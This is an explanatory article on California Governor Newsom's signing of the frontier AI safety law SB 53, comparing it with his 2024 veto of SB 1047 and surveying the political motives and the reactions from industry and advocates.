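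Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball's estimate was only slightly below the usual odds for a late bill that had already passed the Legislature. Newsom had vetoed about 18 percent of the bills passed in the final days of the 2024 session, according to CalMatters (2025), which left a typical one with about an 82 percent chance of becoming law. Ball also had to allow for the possibility that SB 53 would fail in the Legislature or that Newsom would wait until October, so he evidently thought a second veto was unlikely.

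### What the signing message says

California's constitution provides for veto messages but not for signing messages, which are optional. Micheli (2025) explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that a governor may use a signing message to instruct an agency or ask for another bill. These messages are not binding, but agencies and legislators generally follow them.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) begins by describing the law as "state-level oversight of the use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI. Newsom wrote that it would empower the state "to act quickly" to protect the public. This overstated how quickly the state could act, since the Office of Emergency Services would learn of many incidents only after someone had been hurt.

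He then wrote that the working group's report had given California "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and that SB 53 built on it. He recalled asking the experts for the report "last fall", but did not mention SB 1047, Wiener's previous bill, or that he had made the request while vetoing it.

He also didn't use the word "catastrophic" in the message or the press release, although nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) describes the law in its first sentence as a way to stop people from using AI to build a bioweapon or shut down a bank system. Newsom wrote mostly about trust, balance and innovation. He may have wanted to reassure AI companies, or to keep SB 53 from sounding like the bill he had vetoed.

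#### A model for other states

Newsom wrote that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially because the country had no comprehensive federal framework. In a press release, his office called SB 53 "a model for the nation to follow" and the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. It was the first such law, although New York's legislature had already passed a frontier AI safety bill, the RAISE Act.

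Newsom wanted SB 53 to influence national policy through Congress, and wrote that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". State laws can also influence national policy by spreading to other states, which happened sooner, when Illinois legislators largely copied SB 53 in 2026.

#### A future federal standard

About a third of the message is about what California should do if the federal government adopts its own rules. Newsom wrote that the state would have to align its law with national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the Legislature to watch for such standards and to respond while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

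Congress could, for example, require developers to report incidents within ten days but not to publish anything about how they manage catastrophic risk. Under Newsom's condition, California could then accept the federal reports in place of its own, but should keep requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. If Congress also banned states from regulating frontier models, his condition would have no effect.

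Newsom added that SB 53 "fulfills this obligation" to align by letting companies follow an equivalent federal standard, but the law allows this only for incident reports. The Legislature would have to pass another bill to align the rest, which is presumably why he asked it to pay attention.

### How far SB 53 answered the veto

The table sets what Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message against the bill he signed a year later.

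| Objection or demand in 2024 | What SB 53 does | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold based on cost and computing power may not track a model's actual risk | Keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the cost test and adds a revenue test | No |
| Smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous | Places light duties on smaller companies, but only if they train frontier models | Mostly no |
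| The bill ignored high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | Ignores them too, though developers must state a model's intended uses | No |
| It applied strict standards to basic functions | Requires disclosure and sets no technical standards | Mostly yes |
| It might hold back innovation | Has no ban on releasing risky models and asks less of companies with lower revenue | Mostly yes |
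| It lacked an empirical trajectory analysis | Draws on the working group's report | Mostly yes |
| Regulation must keep pace with the technology | Lets developers revise their frameworks, but only legislators can change who is covered | Partly |
| Bad actors should face severe, clear and enforceable consequences | Sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Partly |

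SB 53 answered the complaints about what SB 1047 would have made developers do much better than the complaints about which models it covered.

Newsom's veto message warned about small models, but MultiState reads it as a warning about small developers and says Wiener responded by requiring a transparency report from every frontier developer. A company that trains a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, has no duties under the law for that model unless it also trains a much larger one. Even then, it does not have to publish anything about the biology model, though its risk staff would have legal protection if they reported a catastrophic danger from it.

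Transformer credited Wiener with a different answer, regulating the companies that develop models instead of the models. This is mostly a change of wording, because the law still covers a company only if its models are large enough.

SB 53 is in one respect less adaptable than the bill Newsom vetoed, because state officials cannot change the compute threshold themselves. The law is more flexible about safety practices, since developers can revise their own frameworks as testing improves.

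Newsom was also lenient about the trajectory analysis. The working group did not firmly forecast where AI was heading, and the governor's press release describes its report as an "empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models. This is close to the phrase he had used in 2024, but it omits the word "trajectory".

Both decisions are defensible. A crude threshold does more harm in a strict law, because a harmless model that it wrongly covers may face expensive tests or a ban on release. A mistake does much less harm if the main consequence is having to publish some documents. Newsom never made this argument, and it does not reconcile signing SB 53 with his warning about a "false sense of security". That warning applies at least as well to SB 53, since people who hear that California regulates frontier AI may assume that the state checks whether the models are safe.

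The blogger thezvi wrote after the veto that he did not "buy for a second" that Newsom had thought SB 1047 was not comprehensive enough. Newsom's signing of SB 53 gives this suspicion some support, because a governor mainly worried about small, dangerous models would have had little reason to sign another bill that left most of them out.

### What changed his decision?

The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 was a much milder bill. Unlike SB 1047, it cannot prevent a company from releasing a model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the final text as "a very light-touch approach". Newsom's comments about balance also support this explanation, although he did not say which changes persuaded him. Nobody knows whether he would have signed the July version, which included independent audits and protection for contractors.

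Newsom probably decided so quickly because his staff had taken part in the September negotiations. If he had vetoed the bill, he would have rejected a text that his own office had helped write. In the governor's press release, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" and credited his administration's "partnership". Sneha Revanur of Encode told KQED that her group was proud to have worked with Wiener and Newsom. The talks also suggest that Newsom wanted a bill he could sign, though they do not show why.

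The working group gave Newsom a public reason to change his position. Transformer found it ironic that the group's recommendations mostly resembled the policies he had just vetoed, apart from the near absence of legal liability. This overstates the resemblance, since the group did not recommend a ban on releasing risky models. But the ideas its recommendations shared with SB 1047, such as published safety practices, now came from experts Newsom had chosen. In the press release, the group's leaders said only that SB 53 "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". The group's report made signing easier but did not oblige Newsom to sign, since he could still have vetoed the bill for relying on a compute threshold against the group's advice.

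Opposition had also weakened. In 2024, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and several other federal officials from California had echoed the industry's concerns about SB 1047. Lima-Strong said this hurt that bill's prospects, and neither he nor KQED reports that Pelosi opposed SB 53. This time one frontier developer supported the bill, and OpenAI and Meta did not formally oppose it. After the signing, GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* still named those two companies among its "largest and most vocal opponents". That description fits OpenAI's letter to Newsom better than either company's public record. The weaker opposition is hard to separate from the change in the text as an explanation, because legislators had removed much of what the industry disliked.

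#### Washington and 2028

Federal inaction was the reason Newsom stressed most, but it explains little on its own. Congress had not regulated frontier models in 2024 either, and he vetoed SB 1047 that year even though he accepted that California might have to act alone. The federal government's attitude had since changed. In the veto message, he could point to safety guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing. By September 2025, the White House had begun removing earlier AI rules, and some members of Congress were trying to stop states from making their own. In New York, Newsom described this as a "let it rip" mindset and attributed it to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, according to Russell. He said California supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness".

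This also gave Newsom a political reason to sign. Miller described Newsom's choice as one between pushing back on the Trump administration and pleasing wealthy Silicon Valley companies.

Commentators who expected Newsom to run for president in 2028 disagreed about whether signing SB 53 would help him. Transformer suggested that signing might raise his national profile as someone willing to confront large technology companies, which most of his Democratic constituents distrusted. It added that his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, publicly supported AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028* warned that he might lose major donors. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, had similarly said, "He needs money from the tech industry." CalMatters asked whether he would veto more bills that autumn to look moderate.

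Newsom's ambition could therefore have explained a veto almost as easily as a signature. It better explains why he announced his position at a national event with a former Democratic president than why he took that position. He also vetoed AB 1064, the bill on children's use of chatbots, so he was not simply approving every AI bill that would annoy the White House.

### Reactions to the signature

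Wiener said California was "stepping up, once again, as a global leader on both technology innovation and safety". Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told KQED that the law would create "real accountability" for how companies develop powerful systems, but he still called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork.

Meta and OpenAI responded politely to the law. A Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", presumably referring to the clause on federal reporting standards. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already questioned OpenAI's interest in harmonization. He wrote in early September that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was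 to "make the number of bills go down".

Ahmad Thomas, who runs the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, said his group would work with the governor and legislators to make sure that new laws did not impose "undue burdens" on innovative companies. He did not attack the law directly.

Andreessen Horowitz was more critical. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, accepted that SB 53 had "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups". But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he said might drive start-ups out and entrench the largest firms. That seems unlikely, because the law requires much more of the largest firms. He told Reuters that the biggest danger was the precedent, which could lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". This is a better argument, because another state could copy SB 53's duties without its revenue threshold. McCune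 also described talks with members of Congress about a federal standard as encouraging.

Some groups that wanted stricter regulation celebrated the law. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California called it "a key victory" for the movement to hold technology companies' chief executives accountable.

Most of the criticism that SB 53 was too weak came before Newsom signed it. Transformer wrote in early September that, without audits, its enforcement was more "trust" than "verify" and would depend almost entirely on company insiders speaking up. It also doubted that the bill was strong enough to protect against the existential risks that worry AI safety researchers. Ball thought the bill would do little to reassure ordinary Americans, who were more concerned about losing their jobs and about chatbots that help teenagers kill themselves. He still thought it had some value, especially while Washington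 offered no coherent leadership on AI safety.

Transformer suggested that the law might turn out stronger than it looked, because published safety policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. If nearly every large developer promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and one does not, the victims of an attack that used that developer's model could cite the other developers' frameworks against it.

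In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, a bill to create standards for independent assessments of AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. This suggests he did not object to outside verification in principle, though the July version of the bill left such verification voluntary.
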